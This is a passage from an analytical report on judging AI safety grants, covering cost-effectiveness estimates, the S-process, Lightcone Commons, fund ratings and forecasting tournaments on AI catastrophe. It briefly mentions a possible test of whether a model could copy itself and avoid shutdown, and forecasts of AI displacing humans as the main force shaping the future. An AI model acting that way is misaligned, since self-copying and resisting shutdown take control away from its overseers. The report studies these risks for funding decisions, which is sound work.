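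One basis point of today's population is about 820,000 people, and saving that many would cost about $4.1 billion if each life costs $5,000 to save. The 2023 megaproject bought a basis point of risk reduction for $130 million to $330 million. With these inputs, AI safety is still more cost-effective, but only by a factor of 12 to 31. A pessimistic estimate of what safety research achieves could eliminate that advantage.

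A commenter on the 2023 model quoted a related argument by Carl Shulman. He argued that saving a child 10,000 years ago, when perhaps 7 million people were alive, would have brought forward all later growth by about 1/500,000 of a year. With 7 billion people alive today, that is worth 14,000 years of life, or 700 times the 20 years the child gained directly. Another commenter replied that speeding up history slightly does not reduce the risks that humanity creates for itself, and may only make them arrive sooner.

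The result depends on the population model. If the population is heading for a fixed ceiling, the extra people don't affect its size once it gets there, and the comparable intervention would have to raise the ceiling permanently. Unlimited proportional growth is a doubtful forecast because birth rates have fallen in most countries, but the time of perils and the settlement of other stars are doubtful forecasts too, and the Cross-Cause model applied long-run assumptions only to the catastrophic-risk funds. Its current version includes years lived by people born later as a separate kind of effect, and Rethink Priorities plans to add indirect effects more generally.

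### From a fund's score to a single grant

The Cross-Cause model scores a fund by the mix of work it is likely to support, so every grant the Frontier AI Fund makes gets the same score. The score can help a donor decide how much to give to AI safety, but the fund's grantmakers need other information to compare proposals.

Grantmakers could still borrow the 2023 model's first step and estimate the chances of success and harm separately. Suppose two grants cost the same, and each has a small chance of preventing a catastrophe and a smaller chance of causing one. If both aim to prevent extinction, the value of the future and the weight on the year 2600 multiply both scores equally, so neither affects the ranking.

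| Chances in a million | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents a catastrophe | 20 | 40 |
| Causes a catastrophe | 2 | 25 |
| Score if the funder ignores harm | 20 | 40 |
| Score with harm at face value | 18 | 15 |
| Score with harm counted five times | 10 | −85 |

A funder who considers only the benefits will choose B. Subtracting the harm puts A slightly ahead, and a harm-averse funder would not make grant B even if it were free. Most earlier estimates in this field have no term for harm, so they cannot show such a reversal. The chances in the table would be judgements, and probably less reliable than a judgement about how many trainees enter the field.

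The attitudes to risk are harder to apply to individual AI safety grants. In the field-level example, a $200,000 grant lowered the risk by 0.14 basis points, a 14 in a million chance of making the difference. All of its benefit lies above the 99.9th percentile of outcomes, where the upside-sceptical rule gives a weight of zero. The same is true of nearly every AI safety grant, so the rule cannot rank them by their benefits. If the funder instead evaluates a programme of grants that together lower the risk by five percentage points, the benefits fill the top 5% of outcomes. If those benefits are all the same size, the rule keeps more than half of their value. A funder could therefore reject every grant in a programme but accept the programme as a whole. A funder who is sceptical of long shots has to apply the rule to the complete portfolio and work out how each grant changes it.

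Evaluating the portfolio can also account for grants that affect one another. Rethink Priorities leaves these effects out, and thinks the omission may matter most for AI, where several groups try to influence policy in the same countries and one group's mistake can hurt the others. The loss then appears in the results of grants that did not cause it. The model also applies diminishing returns as a fund grows, without distinguishing between later grants that are less likely to succeed and those that are more likely to backfire. This matters because a funder can keep spending at a lower return if it is only running out of good ideas, but should stop if its next grants are increasingly likely to do harm.

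## Dividing money by evaluators' judgements of marginal value

Some funders rely on the judgement of people they trust, rather than an explicit model, to give away tens of millions of dollars. They ask these people how much good the next dollar would do at each applicant, and an algorithm turns the answers into grants. The best-known method of this kind is the S-process (short for "simulation process"), which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to advise its main donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.3 million of grants that twelve evaluators recommended in 2025, most of them to AI safety organisations.

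### How the S-process works

For each applicant, an evaluator draws a curve showing how the value of another dollar falls as the applicant's total funding grows. The evaluator sets the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between those points. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much money to entrust to one evaluator before the next dollar would do more good if entrusted to another.

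The evaluators then take turns, and each evaluator's next dollar goes to the applicant where that evaluator values it most, given what the applicant has already received. The evaluators discuss the results, choosing topics by approval voting, and revise their curves until the last meeting. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that donors also make final adjustments in some rounds.

Suppose a funder has $300,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ruth and Omar, equally, so each directs $150,000. The applicants are a research lab and a summer school. To keep the example short, the evaluators allocate money in steps of $50,000. They value each step as follows.

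| Applicant's funding so far | Ruth: lab | Ruth: school | Omar: lab | Omar: school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| $50,000 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| $100,000 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| $150,000 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| $200,000 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $250,000 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ruth goes first.

| Turn | Evaluator | Value of next step at lab | Value of next step at school | Choice | Lab's total | School's total |
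|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth | 10 | 2 | lab | $50,000 | $0 |
| 2 | Omar | 6 | 8 | school | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 3 | Ruth | 9 | 1 | lab | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 | Omar | 4 | 5 | school | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 5 | Ruth | 8 | 0 | lab | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| 6 | Omar | 3 | 2 | lab | $200,000 | $100,000 |

The lab gets $200,000 and the school $100,000. If Omar and Ruth had spent their shares without looking at each other's choices, Omar would have given the lab $100,000 and the school $50,000, and the lab would have ended up with $250,000. Taking turns lets Omar leave most of the lab's costs to Ruth. The result is the split Omar would have chosen for the whole $300,000, because all of Ruth's money went to something Omar also wanted to fund.

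The scores have no unit. Multiplying all of Omar's scores by ten wouldn't change the result, since the algorithm compares them only with one another. The evaluators therefore don't have to agree on a measure of benefit, an advantage the method shares with pairwise ratios. An algorithm that averaged their scores would need a common scale. With the scores above, it would give the lab $250,000 and the school $50,000, but Omar could change this to $200,000 and $100,000 by multiplying every score he gave by ten.

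### Enthusiasts and averages

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over projects that everybody is excited to fund. In 2025 the fund included a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages everyone's curves after scaling them to give each person equal influence. It accounted for $3.6 million of the total. The human evaluators worked in three panels, with six people on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. Four of the grants show how differently projects could come to be funded.

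| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| Palisade Research | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 | $1,133,000 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |

These sums probably overstate how much the panels disagreed. Omar gave the school twice as much as the lab, but rated the first $50,000 to each almost equally, at 8 and 7. Once one panel has covered most of what an applicant can use, the others have little reason to add more. FAR AI, a research non-profit, got almost three quarters of its money from the averaged curves, which suggests that many evaluators valued it moderately and few ranked it first.

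The donor's trust in the evaluators also matters a lot. The fund had expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but its three members recommended $14 million, or 41% of the total.

Following the most enthusiastic evaluator makes sense if the best projects look odd to most people, but it also favours projects that someone has overrated. Suppose twelve people independently estimate a project's value, and each estimate has a 90% chance of falling between a third of the true value and three times it. If the errors are lognormal, the highest estimate will typically be about three times the true value. If the project is harder to judge and the range runs from a tenth to ten times the true value, the highest estimate will typically be about ten times too high. A funder who backs enthusiasts will therefore tend to overpay for the projects that are hardest to judge, unless discussion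 moves the outlying estimates closer to the rest.

### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs the forum LessWrong, opened this approach to other funders through a new platform. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join, without committing money in advance (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*).

Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, picks the evaluators personally, and funders can also bring their own. The first group included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI, and Caleb Parikh, who runs the Long-Term Future Fund. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform charges another 3%. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000 for a first round that Habryka estimates takes at least 60 to 80 hours. The fee depends on how much money funders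 entrust to an evaluator and not on how well the grants turn out, so it rewards evaluators for being persuasive.

Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their total giving in the round. Suppose one funder is giving away $1 million and wants a project to have $100,000, and another is giving away $3 million and wants it to have $150,000. They pay $25,000 and $75,000 of the first $100,000, and the larger funder pays the remaining $50,000.

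Every funder would like to go last, so that others pay for the projects everybody wants, and the rule is meant to solve this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thinks that participants can do well by stating their preferences honestly, and that it will be obvious if anyone games the system. Mowshowitz is an evaluator on the platform and has taken part in four rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the example of the lab and the school, neither Ruth nor Omar could gain by misreporting. But if two people want the same project and each also has a favourite that the other dislikes, either could gain by understating how much they value the shared project.

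Lightcone Commons lets funders read all the applications and almost all the evaluations, and watch recorded debates between evaluators, before they commit money. The aim is to help funders become calibrated about the quality of the recommendations. Funders can see how an evaluator reasons from these records, but calibration in the strict sense requires comparing past recommendations with their results, and Habryka describes no system for scoring them that way.

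The closest thing to such a system applies to "direct grantors", who have a budget for immediate grants. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also funds it, the first $10,000 of the round's money goes back into the grantor's budget. Habryka also encourages funders to give larger budgets to grantors whose choices evaluators later rate highly. This gives grantors a reason to predict what evaluators will think, which is useful only if the evaluators are right.

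Lightcone Commons has now decided the first round's grants. Habryka expected it to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and the tentative pledges at launch came to about $24 million:

- $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others gave another $10 million
- about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor
- at least $5 million from two anonymous donors
- about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund
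- about $300,000 from two smaller donors.

Most of the known donors concentrate on AI. Tallinn's earlier grants also went to longevity research and a campaign for the legal rights of rivers.

### Ratings at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants, rates applications instead of drawing curves. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) describes a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion. By 2022, its managers were giving applications numerical ratings and funding those above a bar. According to its payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, the fund made 327 grants totalling $12.2 million, an average of about $37,000. It accepted 37% of applications, or 50% of those that passed an initial screening.

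The managers raised the bar at the end of 2022. By their own ratings, 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would have fallen below the new one. In 2023 they put roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that cleared the bar on hold, because they did not know how much money they would have. Such a bar therefore depends on the fund's budget as well as the projects' merits, and a proposal the fund rejected in 2023 might have succeeded a year earlier.

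Unlike a curve, a rating covers only one grant size. If a project asks for $80,000, a rating can show that the grant clears the bar, but not that $40,000 would have achieved most of the benefit. This limitation matters more for an organisation that could use millions than for a grant that pays one person's salary. The ARM Fund, which Parikh also runs, partly accounts for marginal value. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the fund considers how a project would use additional money as well as the cost-effectiveness of its existing work. It also accepts a high risk of failure when success would be very valuable.

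### Coefficient Giving's bar

Coefficient Giving's bar for grants in global health and wellbeing is that each dollar must produce benefits worth 1,000 in its own unit, the CG$. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an example by Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving about the Jones Act, a century-old American law that restricts shipping between the country's ports. Matthews calculates that Coefficient Giving would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the law ten years early. This implies that early repeal is worth 1,000 × 1.7 million / 0.01, or CG$170 billion. Before Coefficient Giving lowered the bar from about 2,000, the same chance would have justified only $850,000.

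In recent statements on AI safety, Coefficient Giving's staff refer to a required return at the current margin but do not quantify it in basis points or any other unit. A number would be hard to defend because, under the logarithmic model, the price of a basis point varies by a factor of 500 with the assumed effect of doubling the field. Whether a grant met the threshold would therefore depend mostly on that assumption.

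The supply of good projects limits these grants, as does staff time. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at what was then Open Philanthropy, wrote that staff had been somewhat surprised at how few excellent, ready-to-fund projects they found when they looked for missed opportunities. Rating applications doesn't help with projects that nobody has proposed yet. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes how some grantmakers now create projects themselves, for example by writing a plan for a new organisation and pitching it to possible founders.

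These decisions can involve large sums. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all its applicants combined in 2025.

### The case for judgement

Lightcone Commons argues that there are very few reliable proxies for grant quality, and even fewer that are hard to game. Applicants have good reason to pitch themselves aggressively, and if a formula is published, they know what to aim for. A funder who paid for estimated viewer-minutes, for example, would encourage podcasters to buy views. An evaluator who knows the field can discount such tricks, and can also consider what the published models leave out, such as whether a team is honest.

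But people can game judgement too. A commenter on Habryka's post reported seeing manipulative people win grants. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether applicants should study the projects that usually get funded, or whether that would count as gaming the system. Relying on judgement makes it harder for applicants to know what evaluators want, but it also gives charm and reputation more influence.

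A better argument for the S-process is that its evaluators directly estimate marginal value, which is what a funder needs to know. Their curves are guesses, but the published figures for research years and viewer-minutes are mostly averages, so a funder who uses those also has to guess how quickly returns fall.

Judgement also takes little time for the amount of money it directs. If each of the twelve evaluators in 2025 had spent the 30 hours that the Survival and Flourishing Fund allots, they would have directed about $95,000 per hour of each evaluator's time, more than six times the rate for a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. The drawback is that each application gets little attention. Mowshowitz faced over 200 applications in the 2026 round, or about nine minutes each in 30 hours. Mowshowitz spent more than the allotted time, sometimes several times more, but still felt short of time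 and thought the process was clearly breaking down.

Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise, and Mowshowitz plans to do so. Fewer people may then read each application, but more closely. The risk is that no evaluator will be able to champion a good project in an unfamiliar area.

### The case against it

An evaluator's score doesn't show the assumptions behind it. The value of a dollar to a policy group depends on how likely catastrophe is, when advanced AI will arrive, how competent the group is, whether another funder would pay, and whether the work might backfire. Mowshowitz says that evaluators had to make one marginal value reflect many conflicting considerations, and he sees no way to fix this without making the process even more complex. Two evaluators can give the same score for opposite reasons, and neither they nor the donor will notice unless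 they discuss it. If the estimate comes from a published model instead, a reader can find a doubtful factor and replace it.

The algorithm can also contain hidden assumptions. In 2025 the S-process gave a boost to applicants who agreed to take some of their money as a matching pledge, which pays out only if other donors give too. It counted the outside donations as part of the grant's impact. One commenter on Habryka's post, who had received such a pledge, pointed out that many of those donations would have been made anyway. Lightcone Commons has dropped the boost and lets evaluators judge how much a match adds.

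Like pairwise ratios, scores without a unit can't show whether a donor should give to AI safety at all or keep some of the money for later.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the people who know this small field best often run organisations in it. Lightcone Infrastructure was recommended for $1.3 million in 2025, and its head now runs a grantmaking platform and is also an evaluator there. MIRI received $1.6 million in the same round, while its president, Soares, was a Main Track evaluator. However, only $46,000 of MIRI's money came from the Main Track, and a separate panel supplied nearly all of it.

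### Whether either method picks better grants

Nobody appears to have tested the two methods against each other on AI safety grants. Psychologists have found that simple formulas usually predict outcomes such as reoffending or university grades at least as well as unaided experts. This finding gives little support to the models in this field, because those formulas draw on many past cases with known results, while the models mostly draw on the same kind of expert opinion they are supposed to improve on.

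The evidence for expert judgement is no better. Reviewers at the Oak Ridge neutron source did about as well as chance at predicting which accepted proposals would lead to publications. Experts may still be good at ruling out weak proposals, but an S-process depends on how well they rank good ones.

Attempts to learn from past grants remain informal. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a foundation funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave individuals budgets to make grants as they saw fit. Four years later, Young (2026) asked forum readers in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* which of those grants had been most harmful and what Lightcone Commons could do better. The first replies were about how the community should handle complaints.

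A more systematic review is possible. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has published its recommendations for more than six years, and the Long-Term Future Fund has ratings for the grants it made in 2022. Reviewers who had not seen the ratings could judge what those grants achieved. If the ratings are informative, the 28% of grants that would have missed the later bar should have achieved less, on average, than the rest.

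## Which inputs can be checked against outcomes

Nobody appears to have compared the Long-Term Future Fund's ratings with what its grants achieved, but Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has compared its staff's forecasts with outcomes. Staff began recording numerical forecasts about grants in early 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, and *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reviews the results. Most of these forecasts concern what a grant recipient will do within a few years, which is fairly easy to check. Researchers have also collected forecasts of the probability of an AI catastrophe, which are much harder to check.

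### Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its grants

Grant write-ups at Open Philanthropy have an optional section for the investigator's predictions. Each prediction has a probability, an event and a date, such as a 60% chance that the recipient hires analysts within three months. The investigator later marks each prediction true or false, usually when the grant comes up for renewal.

By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, about one for every $1 million granted. Of the 1,345 that had come due, investigators had marked 382 true and 361 false. They had looked at another 115 without reaching a verdict and had not yet scored the other 487.

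Prieto sorted the 743 scored predictions into ten groups by their stated probability. In the lowest group, where the average forecast was 6%, 12% of the events happened. In the group from 70% to 80%, slightly less than 70% happened. The largest error was in the group above 90%, where only slightly more than half happened. That group had only eight predictions, so presumably five came true. Five out of eight is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 83%. This is good evidence that the forecasts above 90% were overconfident, but the sample is too small to show precisely by how much.

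Prieto considered the rest of the curve reasonably well calibrated, but a reader of Prieto's forum post replied that the errors in five of the ten groups all pointed towards overconfidence. A straight line through the ten points supports the reader's view, since its slope has a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to just under 1, and perfect calibration would give exactly 1. The practical effect is small, because with a slope in the middle of that range, about 77% of the events forecast at 80% would happen.

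The average Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The score has three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who knows only that about half of the events happen. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, and here it could have been as high as 0.25. A calibrated forecaster would get a resolution of 0.037 by dividing the events into two equal groups, one in which 69% happen and one in which 31% do. Staff could therefore distinguish likely milestones from unlikely ones, but only to a limited degree.

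Ranking grants requires resolution, the ability to distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Improving it would take more time than staff spent on most of these forecasts, which they made in seconds or minutes. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy suspects that people can become calibrated through reflection and training, but that resolution requires gathering information about each case. If a grantmaker moves $15,000 an hour, spending ten minutes on each of five forecasts would delay $12,500 of other grants. That is less than 1% of a $2 million grant but 25% of a $50,000 grant.

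For comparison, untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, and the combined forecasts of users on the website Metaculus scored 0.150. Both groups could revise their answers, and their questions differed from those Open Philanthropy's staff answered. Such comparisons are weak because a score depends on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive.

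### Time horizons and self-scoring

About half of the predictions covered two years or less, and 13% covered four years or more. Accuracy had no clear relationship with the time horizon. Distant events may still be harder to predict than near ones, because investigators chose their own questions and may have avoided distant events that looked unpredictable. Accuracy fell as the horizon grew in the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers chose the questions, but rose on PredictionBook, a website where users choose their own.

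Evidence about longer horizons is scarce. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at past forecasts made at least ten years ahead and learned little from them. Many were too vague to score, and for others the necessary information was hard to find.

A more serious weakness is that investigators usually scored their own predictions. They could unintentionally interpret ambiguous results in their own favour or choose events that were easy to predict. Some predictions were also about opinions, such as whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, or whether an expert it trusted would think the work very good. These predictions can be accurate even if both the investigator and the expert are wrong about the work. The 743 scored predictions may also be unrepresentative, since many overdue predictions belonged to grants that were still active.

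The results pool all of Open Philanthropy's causes, from vaccine trials to hen welfare. In a quarter of the larger programme areas, the forecasts were no better than answering 50% every time. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a later review, although most of the predictions not yet due in 2022 should have resolved by now. GiveWell has since examined 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 it made about grants between 2021 and 2023. It found its score reasonable but thought it still had a lot of work to do.

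Even a perfect forecasting record would not show what would have happened without the grants. One reason Open Philanthropy gives for making forecasts is that it can check whether recipients succeeded as often as staff predicted, even though it may never know whether a grant caused a recipient's success.

### Experts and superforecasters on AI catastrophe

From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams over several stages. Persuasive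 explanations could win prizes.

The table combines the overall medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* with the medians for AI. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Probability by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
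| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The probabilities in the last row affect cost-effectiveness estimates. Suppose that doubling a $1 billion field lowers the risk by 5% in relative terms. The marginal formula then gives a cost of $46 million per basis point of risk reduction if the experts are right and $365 million if the superforecasters are. Despite disagreeing about the probability, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

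The experts were not a representative sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually worried, so a different sample could have a lower median. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worried, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

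The wording of a question can matter even more than the choice of whom to ask. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and about one in 15 million when it asked for odds. A member of the institute's staff, commenting on the announcement, thought the wording affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts had already thought about the question and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But nobody had tested this, and an effect one thousandth as large would still change an estimate by a factor of several hundred.

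The organisers also had to reward forecasts about 2100 within a few months, so for events after 2030 they paid participants for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. Those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. This is only weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

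### How little debate closed the gap

Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people were carefully updating on each other's evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were about the long term.

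The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. Its paper *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls, on which the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Part of even this small change had little to do with the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had given AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

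Misunderstanding does not explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow:

- The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.
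- The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted theoretical arguments with many steps.
- The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a severe outcome, such as extinction or a lasting collapse in human wellbeing, and the sceptics gave 30%.

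The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

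Under the earlier assumption that doubling a $1 billion field lowers the risk by 5% in relative terms, reducing the risk by one basis point costs $6.9 million at the worried group's final estimate and $1.2 billion at the sceptics'. The two groups still disagreed almost as much after hundreds of hours of discussion, so a funder can't expect a short panel to settle the disagreement.

### The first scores and the 2026 forecasts

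By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, and that superforecasters underestimated it more.

| Outcome in AI | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
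| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results all reflect the same fast progress, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. Independent tests would favour the experts by a factor of about 65, the product of the four ratios. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. For example, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

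Individual forecasters easily beat members of the public, but did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports using a panel rather than a single expert.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey from 19 May to 10 June, which asked about a catastrophe caused by AI. The questions assumed either slow progress to 2030, with AI remaining an assistant to human workers, or rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

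| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The panel also estimated AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century. Rethink Priorities used staff guesses for this input in its model for comparing causes. The median expert put the share at about 30% with slow progress and 67% with rapid progress. Denkenberger and colleagues used a mean of 26%, but for existential risk, which is narrower. A funder who expects rapid progress should probably use a higher share.

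Funders can score forecasts about the speed of progress much sooner. In a survey in April and May, the median expert expected the best AI model at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert also expected AI that outperforms leading professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047, assuming that it arrives this century. These dates affect the research discount rate, so a funder who uses an expert's date can at least check how well that expert predicted the last two years.

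### Why accuracy on short questions may not carry over

The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term catastrophic risk and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so weighting people by their scores would not have favoured either side.

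People who disagree about 2100 often agree about the next few years. The participants most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions, so checking those answers against outcomes can't show which group is right about extinction.

Forecasters can also do well on short-term questions by expecting the present to continue, since most things change slowly, but this habit may fail on AI risk. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its AI forecasters that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. An AI catastrophe would be an extreme departure from the status quo, and a good record on ordinary questions is not evidence of skill at spotting such departures. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, similarly notes that skill in one domain does not necessarily transfer to another.

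Waiting provides almost no information either. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 0.4%, and both think the risk is the same every year. Ten years without a catastrophe should shift the odds between their views by only 1.4%. If a catastrophe does happen, it will be too late to use the scores of their forecasts to improve any grants.

Smaller disasters might provide faster feedback on forecasts. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups think that if such an event happens, there is a one in four chance it will come by 2031. However, respondents most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and a forecaster could understand those dangers well and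 still be wrong about whether AI could cause human extinction.

### Four kinds of input

The two sets of forecasts suggest sorting the inputs to an AI safety estimate by how soon and how directly a funder can find out whether they were right.

| Kind of input | Examples | Feedback | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable | cost, attendance, watch time | at once | agreed definitions and original records |
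| Scored later | hires, papers, milestones, date of a capability | months to a few years | written forecasts and independent scoring |
| Counterfactual | careers changed, projects that would have gone ahead anyway | only with a comparison group | near-miss applicants, lotteries |
| No usable feedback | relevance of a research line, effect on risk, chance of harm | none in time | near-term proxies, conditional questions |

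Counts can be wrong, as the first watch-time figure for Trazzi's TikTok channel was, but these errors are easy to fix once somebody looks at the original data. Definitions cause more trouble, so funders should decide what counts as working in AI safety before they survey a programme's alumni.

The funder can ask each investigator to forecast whether a few events will happen within the next few years, and have someone else score the forecasts. As a rough estimate from Open Philanthropy's record, a forecaster with the typical resolution of its staff needs about 65 scored forecasts before their record clearly differs from answering 50% every time. At five forecasts per grant, that is 13 grants, which a full-time grantmaker could reach within a year or two but an occasional evaluator might never reach.

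The event also has to be defined precisely. The 2026 panel forecast when a major government would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this, because the models were already public. Grant scorers will face similar cases, such as a group that promised "a paper" and published a blog post. A scorer who did not make the grant has less reason to judge such cases generously.

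Measuring the easy inputs better does little to reduce the total uncertainty. Suppose the 90% range spans a factor of 3.25 for the share of a programme's participants who enter the field, as in the invented training grant, a factor of 7 for the judged share, and a factor of 100 for the relevance of their research. If the three errors are independent and lognormal, the range for the product spans a factor of 170. Learning the first share exactly reduces this only to 148. But if the funder is comparing two programmes whose graduates do the same kind of research, relevance cancels out, and a good survey and a comparison group are worth paying for.

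### Near-miss applicants as a comparison group

To estimate how many careers a training programme changed, an evaluator can look at what happened to applicants who almost got in. The judged share follows directly:

judged share = 1 − (share of near misses in the field later / share of participants in the field later).

In the invented grant, 15% of participants later worked in AI safety, and the funder judged that 40% of them did so because of the programme. The funder is in effect assuming that 9% of similar people would have entered the field anyway. A survey of applicants who were narrowly rejected could test this.

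The survey needs many people when both rates are low. With rates of 15% and 9%, each group needs about 160 people, or four cohorts of 40, before a 90% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. With rates of 80% and 60%, 27 people in each group would be enough. MATS is closer to the second case, since about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. If 60% of its near misses did too, the judged share would be 25%. By the break-even analysis for MATS, that would justify the programme at $27,000 per fellow but not at $81,000.

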